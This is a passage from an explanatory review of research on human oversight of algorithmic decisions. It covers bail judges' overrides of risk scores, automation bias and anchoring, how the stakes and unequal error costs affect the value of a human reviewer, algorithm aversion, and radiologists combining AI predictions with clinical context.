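where *M* is the misconduct rate among the people she releases and *A* is the rate among the people the algorithm would release in the same number. A positive difference means that her overrides made decisions worse. A judge who overrides only because she wants to release more people than the algorithm does, but follows its ranking, gets a difference of zero.

*M* is in the court records, but *A* has to be estimated. Judges in this city work rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time are assigned to judges almost at random. The judges therefore see similar defendants, but they release different shares of them. If a judge released every defendant below a certain risk score, her records would show the misconduct rate of that whole group, and some judges come close to this. The researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate for the group against her release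 rate, fit a line through the points and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. They repeat this at other cutoff scores to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

At the release rates the judges chose, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average (standard error 0.5). After correcting for sampling noise, the researchers estimate that 90% of judges (standard error 6.1) would have had less misconduct if they had kept their release rate and let the algorithm choose whom to release. This is the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm, not the share of overrides that were wrong. The researchers put the extra misconduct at roughly 300 offences a year in this one city.

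An estimated 69% of the judges also did worse than a rule that releases people at random. This figure has attracted attention, but its standard error is 14.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 97%. Of the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% (standard error of one point) if everybody were released. Taken literally, this means the judges detained people who were less risky than those they released, but the gap is only slightly larger than the standard error. A safer conclusion is that the judges' choice of whom to detain was, on average, not clearly better than chance.

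Without the fitted line, assuming only that all or none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. But the researchers don't have to extrapolate far, because at most risk scores some judges released nearly everyone. If they extend the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assume the best or worst about the remaining defendants, the share is still at least 87%.

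Another possible objection is that judges care more about violent crime than about missed court dates. When the researchers weight each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, the share is 91%. It rises to 95% when they compare the judges with a more sophisticated machine-learning model instead of the table of points.

In Dane County, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues concluded that the algorithm alone would have made more false positives than the judge. The two results are compatible because an algorithm can rank people by risk better than a judge and still recommend bail for too many of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with the algorithm's actual recommendations, so an overly strict cut-off would count against the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues gave the algorithm each judge's own release rate and tested only how well it ranked people.

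### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm, and the differences between judges were fairly stable. After correction for noise, the correlation between a judge's results in the first and second halves of her cases was 0.64.

Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups by skill. Because the estimates for individual judges are noisy, they classed a judge as low-skill only if the probability that she did worse than the algorithm was at least 90%, and as high-skill otherwise. The high-skill group therefore includes some judges who were just not clearly worse than the algorithm. The group still reduced misconduct by 1.5 percentage points relative to the algorithm, while the low-skill group increased it by 3.5 points.

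Both groups of judges overrode equally often, for people with similar risk scores and criminal records. Experience, gender, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but that estimate is imprecise.

The groups seem to differ in their use of information that the algorithm did not have. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, and compared the judges' actual decisions with the predicted ones. High-skill judges did better than their predicted decisions and low-skill judges did worse, so whatever else the judges considered helped the first group and misled the second.

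Some of the factors that misled judges are visible in the records. Low-skill judges were less willing than the others to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither is a strong predictor of risk. They also overreacted to shocking cases. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges did not react this way. Among all judges, the misconduct rate of those released barely changed after such a case, so the judges who became more cautious were not picking out dangerous people.

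High-skill judges were also more likely to attach conditions such as drug treatment or supervision. In a survey of 28 judges, they put more weight on mental health, addiction and finances, and less on race. This is consistent with their knowing which additional facts mattered, but a survey of 28 people can't establish that. The treatment conditions may also have reduced misconduct directly, so part of these judges' apparent skill at prediction may be due to better support for the people they released.

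### Advice before judgment

If overrides often fail even when useful information is available, one possible cause is *automation bias*, which means giving the algorithm's output more weight than it deserves relative to one's own information. A reviewer with this bias has a low *r* because she leaves errors uncorrected that she could have caught.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, examined whether seeing an algorithm's rating first makes people less likely to correct its errors. Officials see the rating first in systems like RisCanvi, which predicts whether prison inmates in Catalonia will reoffend, and then confirm or change it. They disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The researchers suspected that people treat the rating as a starting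 point and don't move far enough from it.

In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed the same way. Participants also saw a rating of the probability of guilt, high or low, which the researchers had made up and attributed to an AI system. The rating agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants saw the rating before judging, and half saw it after. Across this experiment and a second one, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging.

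The obvious remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the algorithm's, but this may also make them cling to a wrong answer when the algorithm is right. In the medical study that Kahn described, doctors did better when they saw ChatGPT's diagnosis before deciding. The two results are consistent if deciding first protects people from bad advice but also makes them less open to good advice. The better order would then depend on how often the algorithm is wrong. In the Spanish experiment it was wrong in one case out of three, which is high for a system that anyone would want to rely on.

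Explanations present a similar trade-off. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. An explanation raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. If those effects held at any error rate, explanations would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than 52% of the time, and by about 3.4 points if it was right 90% of the time. But they would also make the students worse at catching the AI's errors, which is a reviewer's job.

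### The label on a wrong grade

The participants in the Spanish experiment were laypeople who had to weigh testimony. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave experts an error that was much easier to see. They sent 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made the fair grade 8 and the proposal harsh, while the others saw only one, which made the fair grade 2 and the proposal lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to a colleague or an AI grader, and the teachers then gave their own grade.

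| Proposed grade | Average distance from fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" | Difference after adjustment for teachers' characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 3 points | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (p = 0.003) |
| Too lenient by 3 points | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (p = 0.69) |

Teachers left more of a harsh grading error uncorrected when they believed it came from an AI rather than a colleague. The abstract reports the effect as 22%, which is the adjusted difference divided by the average for the colleague. The unadjusted averages differ by 14%. For lenient grades, the label made no detectable difference, but the estimate is imprecise (interval −0.63 to +0.41) and doesn't by itself rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A test on the combined data did find that the two effects differ.

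Goulas and colleagues propose that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence in a machine, and they attribute about 73% of the effect to perceived ability. This explanation doesn't fit their own data well, because teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the human one in both scenarios, though the gap was smaller when the AI was harsh. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so the ratings may partly be a justification for that choice.

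The size of the errors that remained under either label matters more than the label itself. The proposed grade was three points off, and even with the answer key teachers still ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair grade on average. Some of that gap may reflect lenient grading rather than error, since a teacher may think that a student with one right answer out of five deserves more than a 2 for the attempt. It is harder to explain why so many would refuse an 8 to a student with four right answers. Teachers' grades seem to have shifted towards the proposed grade whoever had made it, which again looks like anchoring.

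Expertise may help people catch an algorithm's errors less than expected. According to the trade publication DHInsights, the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and her colleagues found that doctors were no better than laypeople at noticing that an AI system had misclassified patients. In one of their experiments, patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment, and the doctors did not notice that it had no effect.

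### Blame and scrutiny

Reviewers outside the laboratory also have to consider how a bad outcome would affect them. If a judge releases someone and the decision publicly turns out badly, the judge is in a worse position for having gone against the algorithm's advice than for having followed it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Her results are consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake when they follow a recommendation. If so, judges may follow a recommendation even when they have no particular reason to believe it.

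More public attention does not seem to help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges who faced a competitive election. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain rather than override them, and shortly afterwards they went back to normal. Misconduct rates, which their decisions were supposed to reduce, hardly changed.

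### Effort, and recruiters who fell asleep at the wheel

Checking takes effort, and the reward for it shrinks as the algorithm improves. Suppose careful reading raises the share of errors that a reviewer catches from 10% to 50%, and each error caught is worth €50 to her. If the algorithm errs in 10% of cases, careful reading is worth €2 per case. If it errs in 2% of cases, careful reading is worth 40 cents, and she may sensibly skim. Similarly, the worker in Qi and Wang's model stops checking altogether once the AI is good enough.

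In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications for mathematical ability. Collins (2024) discusses the experiment, then reported in an unpublished working paper, in *Human-AI collaboration*. Dell'Acqua knew the applicants' ability from an international test of adult skills, but it was not obvious from their CVs. Some recruiters had no AI support, while others had an AI that was right about 75% or about 85% of the time. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application and did not improve during the task. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel" and concluded that an AI system can be too good for the person who works with it.

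Collins objects that this leaves out how the AI would have done alone. The recruiters' accuracy in the table is his own reading of the paper's regression results.

| AI support | AI alone | Recruiter's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Stronger AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The three groups of recruiters were about equally accurate. Those with the weaker AI added almost nothing to its accuracy. Those with the stronger AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. Their overrides lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, so their override value was strongly negative even before counting their time. Collins concludes that recruiters should not be involved at all in a simple prediction task like this one. His argument assumes that the AI's advertised accuracy held for these 44 applications, but its accuracy would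 have to be far below 85% to change the conclusion.

The recruiters could have been inattentive and still overridden the AI often if inattention also worsened their own judgment. Under the formula for people who cannot tell good advice from bad, *F* = *h* + *f*(*a* − *h*), their final accuracy of 74.4% implies that they followed the stronger AI in only 17% of disagreements if their own judgment was as good as that of the group without AI (72.3%). If they skimmed the applications and their own accuracy fell to, say, 60%, the same result implies that they followed it in 58% of disagreements. They may therefore have trusted the AI a good deal and overridden it carelessly in the rest.

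Collins also doubts that the difference between the two AI groups would replicate. The result was barely significant on the measure that favoured the weaker AI, which combined the recruiters' decisions with their confidence in them. Besides the different accuracy figures, recruiters read that the stronger AI had been performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the weaker one "well" with "some mistakes", so it is unclear what they responded to. He is more optimistic about the finding on time and effort.

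In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They also showed *automation neglect*, giving the prediction less weight relative to their own information than it deserved. The researchers attribute much of this neglect to overconfidence, as people thought their own judgment was more precise than it was. A reviewer can therefore check a case less carefully because the AI's prediction is confident, and still overrule it based on a quick impression.

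## How the cost of errors changes the case for human control

A common argument for human control is that errors in decisions about surgery, prison or large loans do more harm than errors in picking the next song. This supports human control only if people catch the algorithm's errors and add few of their own. Most of the bail judges and the recruiters with the stronger AI failed to meet at least one of these conditions.

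### Raising every cost at once

The override value per case was $V = \ell\,[\,e\,r - (1-e)\,w\,] - c$, where ℓ is the cost of an error and *c* the cost of the reviewer's time. Higher stakes raise ℓ but don't change the bracketed term, which is the number of errors the reviewer removes per case minus the number she adds. If every error becomes ten times as costly, the benefit of her corrections and the harm from her bad overrides both grow tenfold, while the cost of her time stays the same.

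The next table compares two reviewers who each check 1,000 cases at $10 per case. Both wrongly overturn 45 correct decisions, but the reviewer from the earlier example corrects 40 errors and the other corrects 50.

| Cost of one error | Value of review, 40 corrected and 45 spoiled | Value of review, 50 corrected and 45 spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | −$10,500 | −$9,500 |
| $1,000 | −$15,000 | −$5,000 |
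| $10,000 | −$60,000 | +$40,000 |
| $100,000 | −$510,000 | +$490,000 |

The better reviewer is worth her pay only when an error costs more than $2,000. High stakes are therefore a good reason to pay for a reviewer who removes more errors than she adds, and to take the weaker reviewer out of the process sooner.

### Whether people check better when more is at stake

In the table, each reviewer's performance is assumed to be the same whatever the stakes. If higher stakes made people more careful, human control could still be justified, because the weaker reviewer is only five corrections short of breaking even before her pay is counted.

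Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, compared people with and without real money at stake. In three of their experiments, 2,508 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Only some participants could see AI advice. In the groups with stakes, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing.

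Among people with access to the advice, stakes increased the share of correct answers from 10% to 17% in one experiment, from 11% to 16% in another and from 7% to 14% in the last. In the two experiments where participants had to request the advice, stakes also made them ask for it less often (in one, 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4). Fewer requests cannot explain the gain in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, so some people must have become more willing to disregard advice they had already seen.

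Money therefore helped people resist bad advice, but not by much. In the first two of these experiments, participants with money at stake and no AI got 33% and 27% right, well above those with money at stake and AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI advice were about twice as confident as people without it, even with money at stake. Nearly all the advice was wrong, so a participant who simply distrusted AI more would have looked like a better reviewer. The experiments can show that stakes lead people to correct more errors, but not whether stakes also lead them to reject more good advice.

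Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, used advice that was sometimes right and found no improvement. His 52 participants diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of creatures made of eight blocks, first alone and then with an image classifier that was right in 28 of 40 cases. Johnson told the low-stakes group that the disease was mild and offered them a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. He told the high-stakes group that it was life-threatening and offered them a £4.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%.

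The high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis with AI support but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the classifier's wrong answers. When participants had been right on their own and the classifier was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time under low stakes and 33% under high stakes (p = 0.054). The bonus scheme should have made the high-stakes group less willing to follow the classifier, because always following it would have given 70% accuracy, enough for about £1 of the smaller bonus and none of the larger one.

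This is weak evidence that stakes make reviewers worse. The sample is small, and the money, the accuracy target and the description of the disease all changed together. The two groups also gave the task the same median rating for importance, the top of the scale, so it is unclear how far the manipulation changed what participants felt was at stake. (Johnson eventually paid everyone £4.50, but participants did not know this while they worked.)

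What people are paid for may matter as much as how much they are paid. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that people rely too much on AI advice partly because such tasks are usually designed with the wrong incentives. For instance, a bonus for overall accuracy gives reviewers little reason to check the advice if they can reach the target by agreeing with a good algorithm. Public pressure also raises the stakes, but it did not clearly improve the decisions of the bail judges who faced an election. A surgeon may still check more carefully than a student earning 10 cents an answer, but an employer who relies on that extra care needs to measure it, including its effect on decisions that were already correct.

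### When one error costs more than the other

The stakes can change the sign of the override value if the two kinds of error have different costs. Call a false negative a missed case and a false positive a false alarm, and suppose that a missed case costs five times as much. Suppose also that the weaker reviewer's 40 corrections all rescue missed cases, while her 45 bad overrides all create false alarms. With one false alarm as the unit, she saves

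$$40 \times 5 - 45 \times 1 = 155$$

units per 1,000 cases, although she still lowers accuracy. Her time costs $10,000, so the review pays once a false alarm costs more than about $65, and a missed case therefore more than about $323. From there on, raising both costs together works in her favour.

The direction of her overrides is essential here. A reviewer with the opposite tendency might correct 40 false alarms and create 45 missed cases. She has exactly the same effect on accuracy, but she loses 40 − 225 = −185 units. Most reviewers will do some of both. If a share *p* of the corrections rescue missed cases and a share *q* of the bad overrides create them, the net saving is

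$$40\,(1 + 4p) - 45\,(1 + 4q)$$

If the two shares are equal, this is negative whatever their size. When *q* is 10%, *p* must exceed about 14%, and when *q* is 50%, about 59%. Unequal costs can therefore make a reviewer's overrides beneficial on balance even if she adds more errors than she removes, but only if the costlier error accounts for a larger share of her good overrides than of her bad ones.

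Even then, lowering the algorithm's cut-off may be a cheaper way to get the same benefit. The reviewer saved 155 units by flagging 85 additional cases, 40 of them rightly, and an algorithm with a lower cut-off would also flag more cases. When a missed case costs five times as much as a false alarm, it is worth flagging every case whose probability $p$ is above one in six, because then $5p > 1 - p$. If the owner set the cut-off for equal costs, a good part of the reviewer's contribution may just be a correction of that setting.

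Suppose the next 85 cases in the algorithm's ranking contain 35 missed cases. Lowering the cut-off to include them would save 35 × 5 − 50 = 125 units without any human time. The reviewer still saves 30 units more than that, but those 30 units must now cover the full cost of her work, so the break-even cost of a false alarm rises from $65 to about $333. Angelova and colleagues held each bail judge's release rate fixed for the same reason.

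Lowering the cut-off can also go too far. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), 30 students in Tel Aviv worked with two systems that sorted items into defective and intact. The systems were equally good at telling the two apart, but one had a cut-off set to avoid missing defects. The published error rates imply that about 40% of the items were defective, which gives these results for each system alone:

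| Per 1,000 items | Balanced cut-off | Cut-off set to avoid misses |
|---|---|---|
| Defective items missed (of 400) | 52 | 2 |
| Intact items flagged (of 600) | 78 | 390 |
| Share of flags that are right | 82% | 51% |
| Share of clearances that are right | 91% | 99% |

The cautious cut-off is the better of the two only if a missed defect costs more than about six times as much as a false alarm. If it costs five times as much, the cautious cut-off would be the worse choice, although one somewhere between the two could beat both. The cautious cut-off also changes where a reviewer is useful, because half of its flags are wrong but there are almost no defects among the items it clears.

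The relative cost of false positives and false negatives is often a moral or political judgment, and the case for human control can depend on it. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the cost ratios at which the Dane County judge alone does better than the risk score alone. For missed court dates, the judge has the lower expected loss if needless cash bail (a false positive) is counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio, the data do not establish an advantage for the judge.

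People who call bail a high-stakes decision are often thinking of false negatives, the released defendants who may go on to do harm. The more weight they give to that harm, the weaker this evidence in favor of the judge becomes. The evidence is much stronger for someone who thinks wrongly demanding money from an arrestee is the worse error.

### Errors that nobody can undo

An irreversible error seems to be the clearest reason to involve a person. If someone later notices a wrongly refused loan, the bank can still approve it, whereas a surgeon cannot put back a healthy kidney. Let ρ be the probability that someone discovers and repairs an error afterwards, *k* the cost of the repair and *C* the damage if the error stands. The expected cost of an error is then

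$$\ell = \rho k + (1 - \rho)\,C$$

If *C* is $10,000 and an error has an 80% chance of being repaired for $500, the error costs $2,400 on average. If repair is impossible, it costs the full $10,000. Under the first table's assumptions, the better reviewer would be worth $12 per case when repair is possible and $50 when it is not, before subtracting her pay of $10.

Irreversibility is a good reason to check a decision before acting on it, but it doesn't make the reviewer more accurate. If both kinds of error are irreversible, the stakes are higher and a bad reviewer does more harm. If only one kind is irreversible, the two errors differ in how much harm they do, and the reviewer helps if her overrides tend to prevent the worse one. A person can also postpone a decision until more is known, which may be very valuable if the decision is final and new information is coming. The calculation for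 the 1,000 cases leaves out that option.

This argument is so far untested. The bail studies involve real and sometimes irreversible harm, including violent crime, but they do not compare reversible with irreversible decisions, so they cannot show how irreversibility affects the quality of human review.

In their *Arizona State Law Journal* article *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch give the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a practical reason for human intervention. Flight software that relied on faulty sensor data put the aircraft into steep dives. The pilots could easily have verified that the dives were unnecessary, but even if they had corrected one in time, the software would have overridden them ten seconds later. The crashes are a strong example of people having useful contextual information, and of the damage a system can do when it prevents them from intervening. But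 a designer also has to know how often pilots would switch off such software when the danger of a stall was real.

### Errors that repeat

Both crashes involved the same faulty software, which points to another worry about algorithms, that they repeat their errors. In *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) quote other researchers who say people resist algorithms partly because they believe that human errors are random and algorithmic errors are systematic.

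Repeating the same error across many cases does not by itself change the expected loss. Suppose 1,000 officials each decide one case and each has a 10% chance of error, independently of the others. They will make about 100 errors, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. Now suppose one algorithm decides all 1,000 cases and has a 10% chance of containing a fault that makes every decision wrong. It also makes 100 errors on average, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. The difference matters if damage grows faster than the number of errors, as it would for a bank that can absorb 100 bad loans but not 1,000. Human errors are not fully independent in practice, however. The low-skill bail judges shared some mistaken ideas about who was risky, and reviewers who all see the same wrong recommendation may all shift towards it.

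Finding a repeated error once can be enough to stop it. Suppose a fault affects 5% of cases and a reviewer notices it in 40% of the affected cases she sees. If her chances of noticing it are independent across cases, she has about a 95% chance of catching it at least once in a sample of 150. At $10 a case, the review would cost $1,500, and if 100,000 cases are still to come, it could prevent 5,000 errors. In that sample, she would correctly flag the fault about three times but also wrongly reverse about seven correct decisions, so someone would have to look through her overrides for a pattern. And if the fault is invisible in one file, it may be invisible in all of them. Still, a reviewer whose overrides do harm when judged case by case could be valuable as a source of warnings.

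Some field evidence indicates that people notice when a system is faulty. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied call workers who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The workers used a risk tool that had miscalculated some scores, and the researchers knew both the displayed and the correct scores. Among cases with similar displayed scores, the workers investigated far more of those whose score should have been higher. They were also more likely to override a mandatory investigation if the correct score would not have required one. Overall, their decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones.

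The workers seem to have drawn on other information about the families, which makes this some of the best evidence that people catch an algorithm's errors. But the errors were miscalculated scores, and the benchmark is the tool's own corrected score, so a worker who agrees with it may still be wrong about the child. The comparison also provides little evidence about errors the tool makes when it works as designed.

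### Who chooses the human when the consequences are serious

People may want a human more when the stakes are high, whether or not the stakes justify one. Filiz and colleagues tested this in November 2020 with 143 students in Wolfsburg, and published the experiment in 2023 as *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*. Each student played a businessperson who chose either an algorithm or human experts to carry out a service. The instructions gave the algorithm a 70% chance of success and the experts 60%. Students received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded, which they determined by drawing a card from a pack with the corresponding odds. Choosing the experts therefore lowered expected earnings by 40 cents.

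Each student saw one of six scenarios and rated how serious it was before choosing.

| Scenario | Perceived gravity (0–10) | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Driving service | 8.9 | 52% |
| Evaluating MRI scans | 9.4 | 54% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 45% |
| **Serious scenarios together** | **9.0** | **51%** |
| Dating service | 6.3 | 75% |
| Selecting recipes | 7.9 | 61% |
| Weather forecasts | 5.5 | 76% |
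| **Trivial scenarios together** | **6.5** | **71%** |

The difference of 20 percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.014). Filiz and colleagues call choosing the expert *algorithm aversion* because participants knew that the algorithm was more likely to succeed. They had expected people to be more sensible when more was at stake, and they call it a tragedy that aversion was most common where a failure could take away someone's life or freedom.

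If the stated success rates held in reality, choices in the serious scenarios would succeed 65.1% of the time, compared with 67.1% in the trivial ones. The extra aversion would therefore cause two more failures per hundred services. Most of the damage would occur even without this effect, because choosing the weaker option does more harm when failure is more serious.

The verdict also depends on how participants understood the choice. The experiment varied only the description of the service, so choosing the doctor did not give anyone a worse MRI diagnosis. The students may have answered as they would in life, where in 2020 they had good reason to doubt that a car drives itself better than a chauffeur. Expressing that doubt cost them only 40 cents. A success rate also treats all failures as equal. Outside the experiment, an expert with a 60% success rate could be the better choice if the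 algorithm's failures were much worse than the expert's, and the scenarios did not rule this out.

The scenarios also differ in much more than gravity. Filiz and colleagues compared all ten ways of dividing the six scenarios into two groups of three, and the division by gravity gave the largest difference. Dividing them by the maturity of the technology gave a difference close to significance (53% against 68%, p = 0.056). *When it really matters* (2024), a working paper from the same university, acknowledges that an aversion to self-driving cars or dating platforms could explain the result.

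The follow-up study, *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026), removes this confusion by using a single scenario. In spring 2024, 150 students chose whether to base a company's decision on a management consultant or a computer program, again with success rates of 60% and 70%. Half of them read that the decision hardly mattered. The others read that a failure would do dramatic damage and might end the company, which comes close to an irreversible error. In the first group, 17% chose the consultant, compared with 31% in the second.

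That weakly supports the earlier finding (p = 0.056), as the data are compatible with anything from no difference to about 27 percentage points. The researchers emphasise the 99 business students, among whom the share rose from 12% to 36% (p = 0.008). The published counts imply that the share fell from 30% to 21% among the other 51 students. Perhaps business students took the scenario more seriously, but a subgroup result that reverses in the remaining participants is often due to chance.

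In both experiments, the reward for success was the same whether the described consequences were serious or trivial. Filiz and colleagues expected that paying €8 instead of €4 would make little difference, since each participant sees only one version of the task. That is doubtful, because Marcoccia and colleagues also showed each participant only one version, and 10 cents an answer was enough to change how people used AI advice. The two experiments therefore show only how people respond to a description of serious harm to others when their own potential loss stays the same.

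### Surveys of the people affected

Bambauer and Risch asked 3,971 Americans, recruited online for 50 cents each, to imagine being subject to one of four decisions. They randomly assigned each respondent a human or an algorithm as the decision-maker, and respondents could keep it or switch to the other. They also varied the error rates of the human and the algorithm, the algorithm's speed and the price. For a traffic ticket, for example, the fine was either $250 from both, or $200 from the algorithm and $300 from the judge.

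| Decision | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Bank loan | 58% |
| Coffee shop gift card | 56% |
| Place in a clinical trial | 50% |
| Civil traffic fine | 44% |

Bambauer and Risch conclude that people's preference for human decision-makers grows as the consequences become more serious. Their results fit this only loosely. A loan matters more than a gift card, but the preference for a human did not differ significantly between the two. A promising treatment for one's own disease surely matters more than a $250 traffic fine, yet more people wanted a human to decide the fine. The researchers infer from respondents' different choices that they saw the stakes as different, which assumes what the survey was meant to test. In their pilot study, the preference for a human was about the same for a decision about guilt in a criminal case as for the traffic fine. Respondents may have cared less about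 the size of the loss than about having a judge hear a disputed story.

Practical terms such as price affected respondents' choices more than the type of decision did. When the algorithm was cheaper, 61% chose it, compared with 43% when prices were equal. Some respondents accepted more errors for a lower price. When the human was accurate and the algorithm was error-prone, 17% chose the algorithm at equal prices and 34% when it was cheaper. Respondents initially assigned to the algorithm also had almost three times the odds of choosing it.

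All these decisions were hypothetical, so nobody paid a fine or lost a loan. But respondents lost a real payment of 50 cents when the survey software rejected them for failing an attention check. More than twenty of them wrote to the researchers and asked for a human to overrule the software. They had already lost the money, so a human decision could only help them.

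## What the human knows that the algorithm does not

A chest X-ray can show a cloudy patch in the lung that might be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points to pneumonia and therefore to pus. Without a cough, blood is more likely, and so is cancer. A radiologist can learn about the cough from the referring doctor's notes, but an algorithm given only the image cannot. Agarwal and colleagues use this example to illustrate *contextual information*, the relevant facts available to the human but not to the algorithm.

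Contextual information that the algorithm lacks is a reason to involve a person even if the algorithm predicts better. The more skilled bail judges and the child-protection call workers seem to have used such information, but the forecasters in Zurich had none.

Whether a fact is contextual depends on the algorithm. If a hospital gives a newer system the patient's notes as well as the X-ray, the cough is no longer contextual. But datasets that pair X-rays with notes are hard to build, partly because US privacy law requires someone to go through the text by hand.

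### Why a prediction should never hurt

A Bayesian is an ideal reasoner who starts from a probability and revises it by exactly as much as each new piece of evidence warrants. If a Bayesian also has correct beliefs about how reliable each source is, seeing an algorithm's prediction cannot make her decisions worse on average. Let *Y* be the truth, *H* what the human knows, *A* the algorithm's prediction, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and δ a rule for deciding. Then

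$$\min_{\delta}\,E[L(Y,\delta(H,A))] \;\le\; \min_{\delta}\,E[L(Y,\delta(H))]$$

because one of the rules available on the left is to ignore *A*. She may still be unlucky in a single case.

Combining a human's judgment with an algorithm's can help a lot even if neither is much use alone. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A flag from either one alone implies only a 6.5% probability of disease, because healthy people far outnumber the sick. If both flag the same person and their errors are independent, the probability is 83%.

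The 83% figure depends on the doctor's and the AI's errors being independent. If they always flag the same patients because both react to the same shadow, the second flag adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes it for separate confirmation will believe the probability is 83% and may start treatment. This mistake is *signal dependence neglect*, which means treating the algorithm's output and one's own judgment as independent evidence when they rest partly on the same facts.

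### Counting the same shadow twice

Signal dependence neglect can also cancel out contextual information. In an invented example, 20% of the patients sent for an X-ray have some lung disease, so the odds are 1 to 4. One kind of shadow multiplies the odds by four, which makes them even. The AI detects the shadow and reports 50%. The radiologist sees it too, but for some patients she also reads something reassuring in the notes that divides the odds by four, back to 1 to 4.

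| Patient's notes | Radiologist alone | AI alone | Correct estimate from both | Estimate if she treats the two as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Reassuring | 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% |

In both rows the AI gives the radiologist no new information, so she should keep her own estimate. If she treats its 50% as new evidence, she multiplies her odds by four a second time. When missing a disease is twice as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, a follow-up is worthwhile if the probability of disease is above one in three. She would have been right to send the second patient home, but after seeing the prediction she orders more tests.

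Giving the algorithm too little weight, or *automation neglect*, cannot do this kind of damage on its own. Someone who underweights the prediction but allows for the overlap moves in the right direction and stops too early. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if she weighs her own information correctly, using the prediction this way can change her decisions only for the better. Automation bias can do harm because she may overshoot. Signal dependence neglect can even move her in the wrong direction. If she had put the risk at 60% and the AI predicts 40%, the prediction may be a reason to worry less about a shadow she had already taken into account. But if she treats it as independent evidence, she becomes more worried, because 40% is above the base rate of 20%.

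### X-rays with and without the patient's history

Agarwal and colleagues studied how professionals use such predictions by having their 227 radiologists read X-rays with and without the AI's predictions, and with and without the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The cases came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. Most participants worked for companies that read X-rays remotely for American hospitals, and about 60% had used AI tools in radiology before.

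The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each condition on a list. Participants learned how it had performed in earlier research, saw its output for fifty example patients and read that it used only the image. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

For each condition, participants used a slider to estimate the probability that the patient had it, and said whether they recommended treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad categories, cloudy patches in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it. The researchers counted a condition as present if their five specialists gave it an average probability above 50%.

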